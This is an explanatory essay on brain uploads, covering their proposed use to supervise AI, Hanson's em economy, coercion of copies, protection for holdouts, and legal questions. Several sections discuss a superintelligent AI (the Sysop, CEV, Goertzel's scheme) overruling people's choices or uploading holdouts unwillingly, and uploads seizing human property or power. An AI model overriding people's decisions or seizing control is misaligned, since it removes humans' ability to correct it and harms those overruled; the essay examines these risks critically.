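Some people want to develop uploads before superintelligent AI because an upload would start with human values. An upload of a kind person should already care about people, whereas AI developers have to train a system to care and may fail.

Supporters have suggested several ways to use uploads. They could copy trusted people and run the copies quickly to supervise AI development. They could enhance one upload until it was superintelligent. Or they could study an upload as a working example of human values and use what they learned to build a better AI. The idea still gets serious attention. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a debate, in which Sandberg took part, about a proposal for a fast uploading project that the organiser called "huge if true".

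An early upload may not copy the brain accurately enough to be trusted. Djbinder thinks one with slightly wrong chemistry could well be "effectively drunk or insane". A generic emulation assembled from many brains would be even harder to trust, because nobody would have known that person beforehand, the way people may trust a particular scientist they have known for 30 years.

Uploads would also be expensive supervisors. At a running cost of $40,000 an hour and up to five times human speed, each subjective hour of an upload's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so a project could hire 40 to 200 people for the same money. An upload would be worth the price only if the work needed one particular mind or faster thinking than any human can do.

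Studying values doesn't obviously require an upload either. Researchers can interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models already represent human moral thinking in detail. But a model can describe kindness accurately without being kind, so an upload might still help show how a brain turns values into motives. Much of that knowledge would come from the neuroscience needed to build the upload, before anyone ran one.

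Even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay good. Djbinder expects developers to know AI systems better than emulations, because they can examine the systems' inner workings and will have spent far more effort testing them. That advantage may not last, since engineers could also record every neuron in an emulation, and Amodei expects methods for interpreting artificial networks to help neuroscientists understand biological ones.

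The more serious problem is that people earn trust in ordinary circumstances, where colleagues can object, courts can punish them and nobody lives forever. An upload that could copy and enhance itself would face few of those limits. Amodei worries that efforts to make humans smarter might also make them more unstable or power-seeking. An upload's human origin makes some bizarre goals less likely, but human tyrants show that it doesn't guarantee good values.

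Timing is the hardest objection to answer. If AI is already ahead, enhanced uploads could become the first superintelligence only if everyone stopped improving AI in the meantime. Amodei calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. A halt would badly hurt his company, so he isn't a neutral judge. But djbinder is also pessimistic, and gives a 10% chance that world politics would allow a halt even if emulation proved useful for safety.

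Djbinder also tried to estimate the value of funding emulation research now. Suppose a halt to AI development has a chance h of collapsing each month, uploads take T months to build, and earlier research saves Δ months. The saving matters only if the halt collapses during those Δ months, and the chance of that is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This chance is largest when h is 1/T. Djbinder estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months. With Δ at 0.3 months and T at 12 months, the chance is at most 0.9%. Djbinder lowers it to 0.3% to allow for less convenient timing, then multiplies it by a 1% chance that a halt happens and emulation is useful, and by a reduction in existential risk of ten percentage points if uploads arrive in time. By this estimate, spending $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million.

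Nearly all the inputs are guesses, and the 12-month figure is probably inconsistent with the rest. It assumes that a very capable AI does most of the research, but a halt strict enough to prevent dangerous AI might well prevent that AI too. Human researchers would then need decades to build an upload, the halt would have to last that long, and money spent on neuroscience today would save much more than 0.3 months. If governments instead halted AI development only after building an AI that could safely finish a century of neuroscience, they would already have a powerful AI they could trust, and would have much less need for an upload to protect them from the next AI.

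## What would happen to work, wealth and population?

If uploads could work more cheaply than people, wages would probably fall to roughly the cost of running an upload, while total wealth and the number of minds grew enormously. Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, made this argument in 1994, and most later writing builds on it or disputes it. At 2026 prices, uploads would be far too expensive to compete, so the argument now fits AI better. Parts of it still matter for people who would upload simply to go on living.

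### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. The argument goes like this:

1. The copy has all of the lawyer's skills, so it can start work at once, without a childhood or law school.
2. The lawyer will agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living. That requires a wage that covers its hardware and some minimum standard of living.
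3. As long as wages are above that minimum, she has reason to make another copy.
4. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall until they are close to the lowest that any such upload will accept.
5. The copies produce more than they cost to run, so total wealth grows while wages fall.

A few willing uploads would be enough, provided there were too many of them to agree among themselves to keep wages high.

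Here is an example with invented numbers. A country has 10,000 contract lawyers, who earn $200,000 a year each. Clients spend $2 billion a year on them whatever the wage, so

number of lawyers hired = $2 billion ÷ wage

An uploaded lawyer, Ana, needs $20,000 a year for hardware and electricity, and would find life worth living with another $10,000. So she is happy to copy herself at any wage above $30,000.

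| Lawyers at work | Wage | What a copy earns above Ana's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $170,000 |
| 20,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| 40,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| About 67,000 | $30,000 | Nothing |

By the last row, most of the human lawyers would have left the profession, and nearly everyone still practising would be a copy of Ana.

Ana wouldn't need savings to start copying herself. When the wage is $100,000 a year, a copy could pay a lender up to $70,000 of it and still be glad to exist. Hanson expects investors to finance copies this way, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them and employers could hire them.

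The clients gain $2 billion × ln(200,000 ÷ 30,000), or about $3.8 billion a year, from cheaper legal work. The human lawyers lose at most their entire pay of $2 billion. The clients could compensate them in full and still be $1.8 billion better off. This is how uploads could make almost everyone richer, as Hanson says, but the market wouldn't make the clients compensate the lawyers.

Hanson expected the change to take some time. People learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and a large family of copies might lack the variety of thought that creative work needs. Uploads without good bodies would also replace programmers sooner than janitors. In contract law, though, thousands of identical lawyers could be an advantage, because a client who trusted one could trust them all. Some families might limit their own copying to recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge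 more for a program than it costs to copy. That would keep wages up only until a rival family learned the same trade.

### A thousand clans

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of uploads, which Hanson calls "ems". He expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware by the time 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. Their members would be as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and might work 12 hours a day.

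Short-lived copies called "spurs" would do most of the work. A spur is a copy of an em made at the start of a working day that retires or ends by the close of it, often after a single hour-long task. Using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody would keep what a spur had learned. Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as something they had chosen not to remember, rather than as a death, and in 1994 he compared it to being too drunk to remember a party.

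Biological humans could no longer earn wages. But they would own much of the capital, and Hanson expects them to become rich as a group while their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

### Would the copies agree?

Hanson's 1994 argument assumes that copies consent to exist, but the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that anyone would ask them. He argues in the newsletter Bet On It that employers could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then threaten every other copy with pain unless it matched their performance.

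Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. He argues that ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets the best from such people by torturing them. But Caplan had already pointed out in his 2016 Econlib review that employers avoid using pain today because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

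Hanson also argues in the book that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the lawyer example, some profit remains. An owner who paid only for a copy's hardware would spend $20,000 instead of $30,000, so enslaving a copy would be more profitable than hiring one whenever coerced copies did more than two-thirds as much work as free ones. After reading up on the economics of slavery, Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he could find no rationale for Caplan's claim that all ems would be slaves. He may be right, but competition alone wouldn't prevent some from being enslaved, and preventing it would require legal rights for copies.

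Many people would surely refuse to be copied into a life of low-paid work. In Hanson's model their refusal wouldn't protect wages, because the few who accepted could be copied to fill all the jobs. A limit on copying would protect wages, and Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could enforce one, but he thinks it would require a lot of surveillance. The amount of surveillance needed would depend on the hardware. A million uploads that needed 20,000 chips each would be hard to hide, but a government would struggle to find uploads that each ran on one small device.

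### Who would get rich?

If workers multiplied faster than the other resources the economy needs, each extra worker would add less to output, and the owners of those resources would gain. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies this reasoning to AI. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be an enormous task.

A standard textbook formula shows how large the effect could be:

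output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

L is the number of workers, K is capital such as land, buildings and machines, and A stands for technology. If L grows 1,000-fold while K and A stay the same, output grows 100-fold, wages fall to a tenth, and each unit of capital earns 100 times as much. The exponents roughly fit today's economy but might not fit one full of uploads. Capital would also grow, which would reduce the fall in wages.

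People who owned a typical mix of assets, including shares in companies that lent to uploads, could stop working and still get richer, while people who owned nothing and lived on wages could lose their entire income. Hanson therefore advised people in 1994 to invest in mutual funds and property, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets.

He advised governments to accept uploads, or at worst to tax them and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Unless countries acted together, a ban would only cause uploads to appear elsewhere. He conceded that politicians often fail to find deals that benefit everyone, and that identifying the losers would be hard. The tax would also seem strange to the uploads, since it would take money from billions of poor copies and give it to relatively rich humans.

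Humans' wealth would be safe only while uploads respected their property. Caplan's review notes that fast uploads would live through many generations in one human year. He estimates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in any one human year would be around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical for uploads, a year would contain about 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance would be about 18%.

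Hanson proposes integrating uploads with humans. People rarely rob retirees, partly because doing so would threaten laws that everyone relies on, and uploads who shared banks and courts with humans would have a similar reason not to rob them. He calls this a reasonable hope and says he can offer few guarantees.

### What kind of people would be left?

In Hanson's account, falling wages would also change the makeup of the population. The uploads who copied themselves most would be capable people who would work for very little and valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking borrowers with the most extreme and pliable values, because those borrowers would be the most likely to repay. Someone might use drugs or torture to alter an upload's values, restarting from the same saved state after each failure. Hanson doesn't advocate this, but expects somebody would do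 it if it worked.

He doesn't predict that uploads would become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money, and those who copied themselves too little would be outnumbered. The winners would be families that earned the highest long-term return on their copies, training and even leisure. They would give up "frills" that didn't make them more productive. Raising children would rarely be worth the cost, because an adult copy could start work immediately.

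In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what this process might eliminate. People may enjoy music, humour and romance partly because such displays helped their ancestors attract mates and allies. An upload could prove its abilities with a test result instead, and spend the time working. In a bleaker scenario, uploads would hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until the economy was full of intelligent activity and nobody was conscious. Bostrom argued that people who gave up their hobbies could outcompete those who kept them, and that only a globally coordinated policy might stop this.

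Hanson expects milder changes because brains are so complicated that engineers could safely alter them only in limited ways. Uploads might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting without losing the underlying capacities. Caplan's review argues that employers would copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson responds that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably like us. This is good evidence that people can work very long hours without becoming robots, but it doesn't show what would happen if employers chose from millions of candidates and copied only the most compliant.

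Selection could also act on groups. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though their unity could help solve problems that require worldwide cooperation.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes a future good. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson reports that the blogger Scott Alexander dislikes civilisation moving away from the values of our forager ancestors, and doesn't think a larger population, greater comfort and longer lives make up for it. Hanson is more willing to count a future as good if its inhabitants find their own lives worth living. The weakness of that standard is that selection would favour people who were satisfied with very little.

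### Could the economy double every month?

Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* that the world economy would double every few weeks, and gives two main reasons. First, some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in about three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Second, the economy grew much faster after people took up farming, and faster again after the industrial revolution. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month.

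In his review, Caplan calls these arguments "astoundingly weak". He lists obstacles such as zoning laws, scarce natural resources and any essential task that uploads did badly. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a shorter assessment, also for Econlib (2016), he says the economy will never double in a year. Hanson replies that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that the first city or nation to remove the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

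Caplan's case against monthly doubling is the more convincing one, though "never" is too strong. Two earlier jumps are very little data. The printer is a poor model for the machines that matter most, because uploads would need more chip factories and power stations, which currently take years to build. If energy use grew as fast as output, 13 monthly doublings would take it from today's 20 terawatts to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so he doesn't need growth to continue for long, but even one year at that pace would require enormous gains in efficiency.

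Hanson's wage argument doesn't depend on the economy doubling every month. If uploads were cheap enough to compete, wages could fall even in a slow-growing economy.

### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* gives another reason to expect fast growth. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the last few centuries, people began having fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this feedback loop. A machine that copied people would restore it.

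Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines 100 people who produce 100 units of goods. They can make one copy of a person for every ten units, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas grows with the population, output rises by 15.5% in the second year and 33% in the tenth, and nearly doubles in the fifteenth. Karnofsky acknowledges that growth might not accelerate like this if good ideas became harder to find faster than the population grew.

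By the fifteenth year in this example, each person produces about six times as much as at the start. Hanson's uploads stay poor because copying continues until it is no longer profitable. Karnofsky's copies can grow richer because new ideas arrive quickly and resources such as land and energy don't run short. A boom could also come first, followed by poverty once there were as many copies as the available resources could support. Karnofsky says the result could be an end to scarcity or a "dystopian race" to make the most copies.

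In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights. They could live in virtual worlds without hunger, disease or violence, and would need little except computers to run on. A temporary copy could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant life at low speed, a kinder fate than Hanson expects for such copies, which he calls spurs and thinks would end. On current chips, though, a slow copy would take up as much memory as a fast one. Karnofsky admires *The Age of Em* but doesn't expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much. He thinks such a world could be very good or very bad, depending largely on how its early years went.

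### What an uploaded worker would cost

All of this assumes that uploads are cheap. At the current estimate of $40,000 an hour, an upload would cost 400 times as much as a human lawyer who earns $100 an hour ($200,000 for 2,000 hours of work).

An upload would have to become about 17,500 times cheaper to run at the $20,000 a year in the lawyer example. That would take about 27 years if hardware prices fell tenfold every 6.4 years, the slower of the two computing trends in the 2008 roadmap. At the same rate, matching the human lawyer's $100 an hour would take about 17 years. Both would probably take longer, because memory has improved more slowly than processing.

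An upload would find it much harder to compete with AI than with the human lawyer. At $10 to $30 per million tokens (words or parts of words), an AI model can write a 2,000-word contract for less than ten cents. If it used a hundred times as many tokens to plan and check its work, the cost would still be under $10. An upload who took four hours to write the contract would cost $160,000.

Cheaper chips wouldn't close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. The chips for one upload could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model, so the upload would be the better use of the hardware only if it earned more than all of them together. Uploads could therefore be priced out of work before biological humans, who don't need chips to think.

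Hanson avoided this problem by assuming that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Bayesian Investor's review, *The Age of Em* (2016), found that the book's most uncertain assumptions were about how hard intelligence is to understand. AI progress since then has made those assumptions look much less plausible.

Uploads might still find paid work where customers wanted a particular person. Karnofsky imagines copies of Beyoncé recording as many albums as the market could support. A star who can fill a stadium might earn $40,000 an hour, though each extra copy would make the others less special.

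Hanson's wage argument still holds if AI takes the place of uploads. Companies can copy a trained AI immediately, and will keep adding copies as long as each earns more than its hardware costs. The main difference is that pay could fall further, because an AI with no needs of its own doesn't require the extra $10,000 that made Ana's life worth living. Hanson noted in 1994 that owning assets instead of relying on wages would also make sense as preparation if AI came first.

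### If people upload in order to live on

An upload who couldn't find work would need another income to pay for hardware. At a 4% return, they would need savings of $500,000 if the hardware cost $20,000 a year, and almost $9 billion at today's cost of $350 million a year. They would also have to outbid AI companies for the chips, so hardware might stay expensive even as the technology improved. Much like Hanson's retired humans, these uploads would live on capital or public support in an economy that no longer needed their labour.

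Copying could still transform the population. Suppose there are a million uploads and only 1,000 of them like making copies. If each makes one copy a year, and the copies do the same, there will be over a million of them after ten years, and they will outnumber the other uploads. Hanson worried about a slower version of this among biological humans, citing the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century.

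Without jobs, however, the copies would bring in no money. Someone with $512 million could divide it among 1,024 copies and leave each with the $500,000 it needed, but doubling the number of copies again would leave all of them short. Borrowing wouldn't help, because the copies would have no wages to repay the loans.

Public support could remove that limit. If a government paid every upload $20,000 a year, each new copy would have its own income, and the people who most enjoyed copying themselves would take a growing share of the budget. A fixed payment to each original person, shared among all their copies, would avoid this, but someone who made too many copies would leave them all without enough to live on. A limit on publicly funded copies would protect the copies better.

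Selection would continue, but employers would no longer be choosing workaholics, so an upload who spent all day playing the violin would be at no disadvantage unless the hobby cost money. Instead, thrifty people would end up owning more of the world, and those who wanted copies and could afford them would become more numerous. Bostrom's fear of a joyless workforce would then apply mainly to AI.

Hanson's proposal to tax uploads to compensate the workers they replaced would also need to change if AI replaced the workers instead. A tax on uploads would then fall mostly on people living off their savings. Money for displaced workers, and for uploads who couldn't pay for their own hardware, would have to come from the owners of AI and other capital.

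## Who would be uploaded first, and what protection would uploads and holdouts have?

Uploading would begin with a few people and take decades to reach everyone, even if it went very well. Suppose one person uploads in the first year and the number doubles each year after that. Uploading 8.2 billion people would take 33 years, and nearly half of them would be uploaded in the final year. By then the first upload, running at five times human speed, would have experienced 165 years.

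During those decades, some people would be far more capable than others, who would depend on their restraint. But the early uploads would depend on whoever ran their computers to keep them alive.

### Who would go first?

A scan would cost $1 billion or more and running an upload about $350 million a year, so the first people uploaded would be either very rich or funded by a government or company. They would probably also be dying or already preserved, since most legal systems would treat a fatal scan of a healthy person as a crime.

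Bostrom accepted in the 2003 Transhumanist FAQ that new technologies help people with money and skills first. He didn't think this justified banning them, and preferred progressive taxes and publicly funded services, including genetic enhancements covered by social security. Under this plan, elected governments would hold the power and holdouts would keep their ordinary legal rights. He argued that the law already protects people of unequal ability, since the tallest 90% of the population could kill or enslave the shortest tenth but don't.

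That is reassuring about moderate differences. But unlike tall people, a thousand copies of one upload might have a common plan. Governments would also have to collect taxes from people who could think much faster than tax officials. Bostrom treated a being capable of taking over the planet as a separate case, and wanted its creators to show beforehand that launching it was safer than the alternatives.

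A larger first group might be less dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that more emulations exist at the start. Presumably many scans would then be waiting when neuroscientists learned enough to emulate them. Eckersley and Sandberg are more confident that emulation would be safer if it came early, when slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

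### Could others upload the unwilling?

Leitl doubted in 2001 that early uploads would wait, and compared uploading to a train that some people refuse to board. When the train moves, it restructures everything in its path, including the platform, and the people still on the platform probably die.

Leitl also discussed the alternative of uploading holdouts against their will. Leitl asked whether a holdout's refusal was really informed, and whether others had to respect it or could assume that holdouts were "just being difficult". People uploaded this way would have a day or two to decide whether they liked their situation, and could then choose to terminate themselves. Leitl called this a tough choice and did not settle it.

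Uploading holdouts by force would override the refusal of conscious people, though supporters could call it a rescue. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because nearly everyone would want them to, but many countries let a competent adult refuse even a life-saving blood transfusion. The uploaders would also be causing the danger, and if their expansion would kill the people on the platform, they could stop expanding.

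Offering to end the upload afterwards wouldn't repair the lack of consent. A destructive scan leaves no body to return to, so a person who wanted to stay biological could choose only between life as an upload and death. If the biological view of identity is right, the holdout would already be dead, and the upload making the choice would be someone else. The people running the computer could also adjust the upload until it agreed with them.

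Leitl's worry about uninformed refusals is still fair, but it is a reason to give holdouts better information. They could spend time with uploaded friends, ask awkward questions and change their minds years later.

### The Sysop

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a future in which nobody would have to rely on the restraint of early uploads. A friendly superintelligence, the Sysop, would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked with their own property, but any attempt to harm someone else would fail. For example, a man who tried to turn a piece of matter into a laser aimed at your house would get an "illegal operation" error.

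He gave two reasons for having a single guard, both prompted by Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploads live in many self-governing "polises". The first was that a polis might attack the others. If every new superintelligence had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, a group of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The second was that a polis with perfect defences might create and torture trillions of people, and outsiders could not stop it.

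Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to offer everyone, rich or poor, a choice: upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system, or stay on "Old Earth", perhaps only while they thought about it. He borrowed the name "pedestrians" for holdouts, because pedestrians are slow but drivers aren't allowed to run them over. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* likewise told frightened readers that a safe Singularity would let them live "Singularity free" while others transcended.

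Yudkowsky thought it would be fair to leave the Earth to the holdouts if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the solar system's mass. With today's population, that would take about 25,000 holdouts if the Sun is counted, or 18 million if only the planets are. The Sysop would watch them unobtrusively to prevent anyone from tormenting a mind on a home computer.

He also proposed a rule against copying people into poverty. Anyone who created a new person would have to give them a "Minimum Living Space", meaning enough matter, energy and computing power to live on.

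The scheme's weakness is that one AI would hold all the power. Yudkowsky thought that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved, and that an AI needn't share the flaw. But an incorruptible AI could still be wrong about what counts as harm, and people would have no other authority to appeal to. Yudkowsky described the Sysop as his own guess about what a friendly AI would choose, and accepted that such an AI might find good reasons to prefer many independent civilisations.

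### Why Yudkowsky moved on

By 2004, Yudkowsky no longer thought programmers should begin with an absolute right to refuse interference. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI should first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up together for longer, and then act where those wishes agreed. For example, if Fred decides on box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his "volition" is box B.

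Yudkowsky wrote that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. This is very close to the rule that the Sysop would have enforced. He gave two main reasons for his change of mind:

- **He was no longer sure the rule was right.** Much of human life involves people affecting each other without permission. An infant doesn't want to become a human adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's own wishes might turn it into something else entirely.
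- **A mistake would be permanent.** Humanity could start with a collective decision and later grant everyone absolute rights. If it started with absolute individual rights, nobody would have the authority to correct them. Yudkowsky called this "a one-way hatch".

The reasoning about mistakes is good, but the new scheme protects holdouts less. Decisions would be based on an AI's model of what humanity would want. Yudkowsky listed "Maybe everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not" among things that might shock people today. He also accepted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He guessed that people would choose to add a bill of rights, but refused to write one for them.

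Yudkowsky's main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The decision would then depend on one person's tolerance for strange futures. An AI could also overrule a holdout by claiming that a wiser version of them would agree, which raises Leitl's question again. Yudkowsky thought humans should never overrule each other this way, because if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He didn't think the same limit had to apply to a superintelligence.

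Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes trying the scheme only if developers are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

### What is a holdout's choice worth?

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, proposed a principle called Voluntary Joyous Growth. A superintelligent AI would try to increase happiness, choice and growth, which Goertzel defined as the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. A simple way to write it is:

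value = a × happiness + b × growth + c × choice

The weights a, b and c set how much each one matters. Goertzel included choice because humans are far from maximally happy, so an AI that cared only about happiness and growth might painlessly replace them. But if two beings want incompatible things, the AI sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth.

A holdout could easily lose such a dispute. The energy that an average person uses today could run about 120 uploads as efficient as brains. If energy ran short, the holdout could keep her share only if the AI valued her choice more than the lives of 120 possible uploads. Goertzel also considered putting choice first and using happiness and growth only to settle conflicts, but this wouldn't help her because they would then settle the dispute over energy.

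Goertzel's main alternative was "AI Big Brother", a dictator designed to keep the peace and stop people from creating dangerously advanced technology. Holdouts would probably be safe under it, but people who wanted to upload might never get permission.

### Moving together

People could instead agree to become more capable at the same pace. Yudkowsky's one piece of advice for humanity after the Singularity was "Take it sloooow." Goertzel described a cautious policy that would keep human life basically as it is, allow slow research, and perhaps leave the big decision to later generations.

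For uploading, the agreement might forbid anyone to run faster than real time or redesign their mind until everyone who wanted to upload had done so. Holdouts would then live beside uploads of roughly ordinary ability, at least until those limits were loosened. The agreement would also need to set a minimum speed. A Gizmodo report on Sandberg's work raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can take part in the rest of society.

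One objection to delay, given in Bostrom's FAQ, is that about 150,000 people died every day in 2003, so holding back life-extending technology for a week would mean about a million more deaths. This is a strong reason not to delay scanning but a much weaker reason not to limit enhancement, because a dying person could upload immediately, live at normal speed and wait to become superintelligent.

Cheating is harder to deal with. Inspectors would hold the power. Once an upload could run on one small device, they would need to watch almost every computer, and their job would start to resemble the Sysop's.

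Holdouts might prefer to live apart. Bostrom thought an ideal society might let people form secluded communities and follow traditional ways of life, as long as outsiders could still protect vulnerable members. Children would be the difficult case, because a child born in such a community never chose to stay biological. She would need a real chance to leave as an adult.

### Laboratory animals and damaged people

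Animals would face the first dangers. Sandberg expects researchers to begin with pond snails, fruit flies and similar creatures before moving on to mice, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge reports that this means assuming an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly.

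A virtual mouse would therefore get at least the protection of a laboratory mouse. If an experiment would hurt a living animal, researchers could block the emulation's pain signals, perhaps more precisely than any drug could. The rule is sensible because it prevents a lot of suffering if the emulation can feel, and has little downside if it can't.

It works less well for emulations that go wrong. A faulty mouse emulation might suffer in ways that no living mouse does, and researchers might not recognise the signs. Software also removes the practical limits on numbers, so a team could repeat a painful mistake 10,000 times overnight without buying another animal.

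The first human emulations might be confused, terrified or unable to speak. Sandberg has asked when to switch off such an emulation, and whether to store it instead. Unless the volunteer asked for deletion, storage seems better, because it is cheap and later researchers might be able to repair the mind. Volunteers should leave instructions before the scan, including how much damage they would be willing to live with.

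A volunteer's consent to the risks covers the upload only if the upload is the same person. If it is someone new, it has not consented, even though it remembers doing so.

Backups would change what it means to kill an upload. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes "partial deaths", in which an emulation dies and returns from a backup without its latest memories. Someone with a backup from last night would lose a day. An upload running at five times human speed would lose five years of experience if its last backup was a year old.

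### Whoever owns the computer

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, adopts a definition under which someone is extremely vulnerable if they need something to flourish, only one other person can provide it, and that person can withhold it at will. An upload with a single host meets all three conditions. Chomanski compares its position to a small child's, except that the upload has an adult mind and its dependence may never end.

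Chomanski asks whether it could be right to create someone so vulnerable. In a thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent human life, but the child will carry an implant through which Balthasar can change its personality or kill it. Balthasar may accept if everyone in the world always acts justly, but not if they are selfish sadists. Real people are in between, so the answer depends on the institutions that restrain them.

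Chomanski thinks several competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority, which is almost the opposite of the Sysop. Competition would let a mistreated upload move to a better host. But it wouldn't protect a captive in Yudkowsky's torturing polis, who couldn't look for another host or call for help. Uploads would also need a legal right to leave and inspectors who could enter any data centre capable of running a person.

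Using several hosts also makes theft more likely, even as it makes total loss less likely. Suppose each host has a 5% chance of losing its copy in a given year. With three independent hosts, the chance of losing all three copies is 1 in 8,000. But if each copy also has a 1% chance of being stolen, keeping three raises the chance of at least one theft to about 3%. Encryption would help protect a stored mind, but the chips that run it normally have to work with unencrypted data.

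A thief could threaten a stolen copy until it revealed a password, resetting it to the same saved state whenever a threat failed. The original might never learn that the copy existed.

Early uploads would be hard to steal because of their size. Sending 3.5 petabytes over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second would take more than three days, and the thief would still need a huge data centre to run the copy. Compression might make uploading affordable, but it would also make kidnapping much easier. An upload compressed to one terabyte could be sent over the same link in 80 seconds.

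Eckersley and Sandberg think computer security could determine whether emulation is dangerous for everyone else too. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors. If attackers can easily steal computing time, it is more likely to destabilise world politics, presumably because a group could seize other people's machines and fill them with its own copies. They tentatively favour publishing the technology openly, which would probably help if processors are secure but might make things worse if they aren't.

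### Who gets Dave's house?

Dave, the man who went in for a scan, owns a house. If the scan destroys his brain, existing law would almost certainly treat him as dead. His marriage would end and his heirs would get the house. The upload would have no claim to it, even if it remembered paying the mortgage for 20 years.

Dave could put money in a trust to pay for the upload's hardware. US states already allow trusts for the care of pets, with a human to enforce the terms, and an upload might at first have roughly the same legal standing as a pet.

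If the scan leaves Dave alive, the simplest rule is that he keeps all his property. If the upload got half, which sounds fairer, anyone who secretly copied Dave would create a new claim on his house. It would be better to enforce an agreement that Dave signs before the scan. He would have good reason to make it fair, because both successors will remember signing it and he may expect to wake up as either.

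Crimes are more complicated. Suppose Dave embezzles money on Monday and uploads on Tuesday. If the upload bears no responsibility, uploading becomes a way to escape justice. If there are ten uploads, all of them remember stealing the money, but the victim lost it only once. A court could order one repayment from whichever of them has the money, and ban all ten from handling other people's accounts. A copy that Dave made on Sunday, before he had thought of the theft, should not be blamed.

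A murderer could exploit that last rule by planning the crime, saving a backup, killing his victim, deleting himself and having a friend restore the backup. The restored upload has killed nobody, but he planned the murder and arranged to survive it, so it seems right to hold him responsible. The judge would also have to specify whether a sentence is measured in calendar time or in the upload's subjective time. An upload running at five times human speed would serve ten subjective years in two calendar years.

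### How many votes does Ana get?

Ana, the uploaded lawyer, could double the number of her copies 20 times and have 1,048,576 of them. Bostrom and Shulman have pointed out in joint work that democratic rules assume people reproduce slowly. If minds can copy themselves quickly, a society has to limit either the copying or the political power that comes with it. There are several ways to do this:

| Rule | Votes for Ana and her copies | Main problem |
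|---|---|---|
| Every copy votes | 1,048,576 | People can buy elections by buying hardware |
| All copies share the original's vote | 1 | A copy who has lived apart for 30 years has almost no say |
| Each copy votes after 18 years | 1, then 1,048,576 | It only delays the problem |
| Copying requires a licence | One per licensed copy | The government chooses its own voters |

Having all copies of a person share one vote seems the safest way to start, because nobody could gain voting power by copying themselves. Copies could later earn separate votes as their lives diverged, perhaps with a yearly limit on new votes. Unauthorised copies shouldn't reduce the victim's share, or a thief could dilute an opponent's vote by copying them. The length of government terms would also be a problem, since an upload running at five times human speed would experience a four-year term as 20 years.

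Votes alone wouldn't protect holdouts. Once most people had uploaded, the majority could vote to take the holdouts' land even if no upload had copied itself. A constitution would have to protect holdouts' bodies, homes and basic supplies from an ordinary majority vote.

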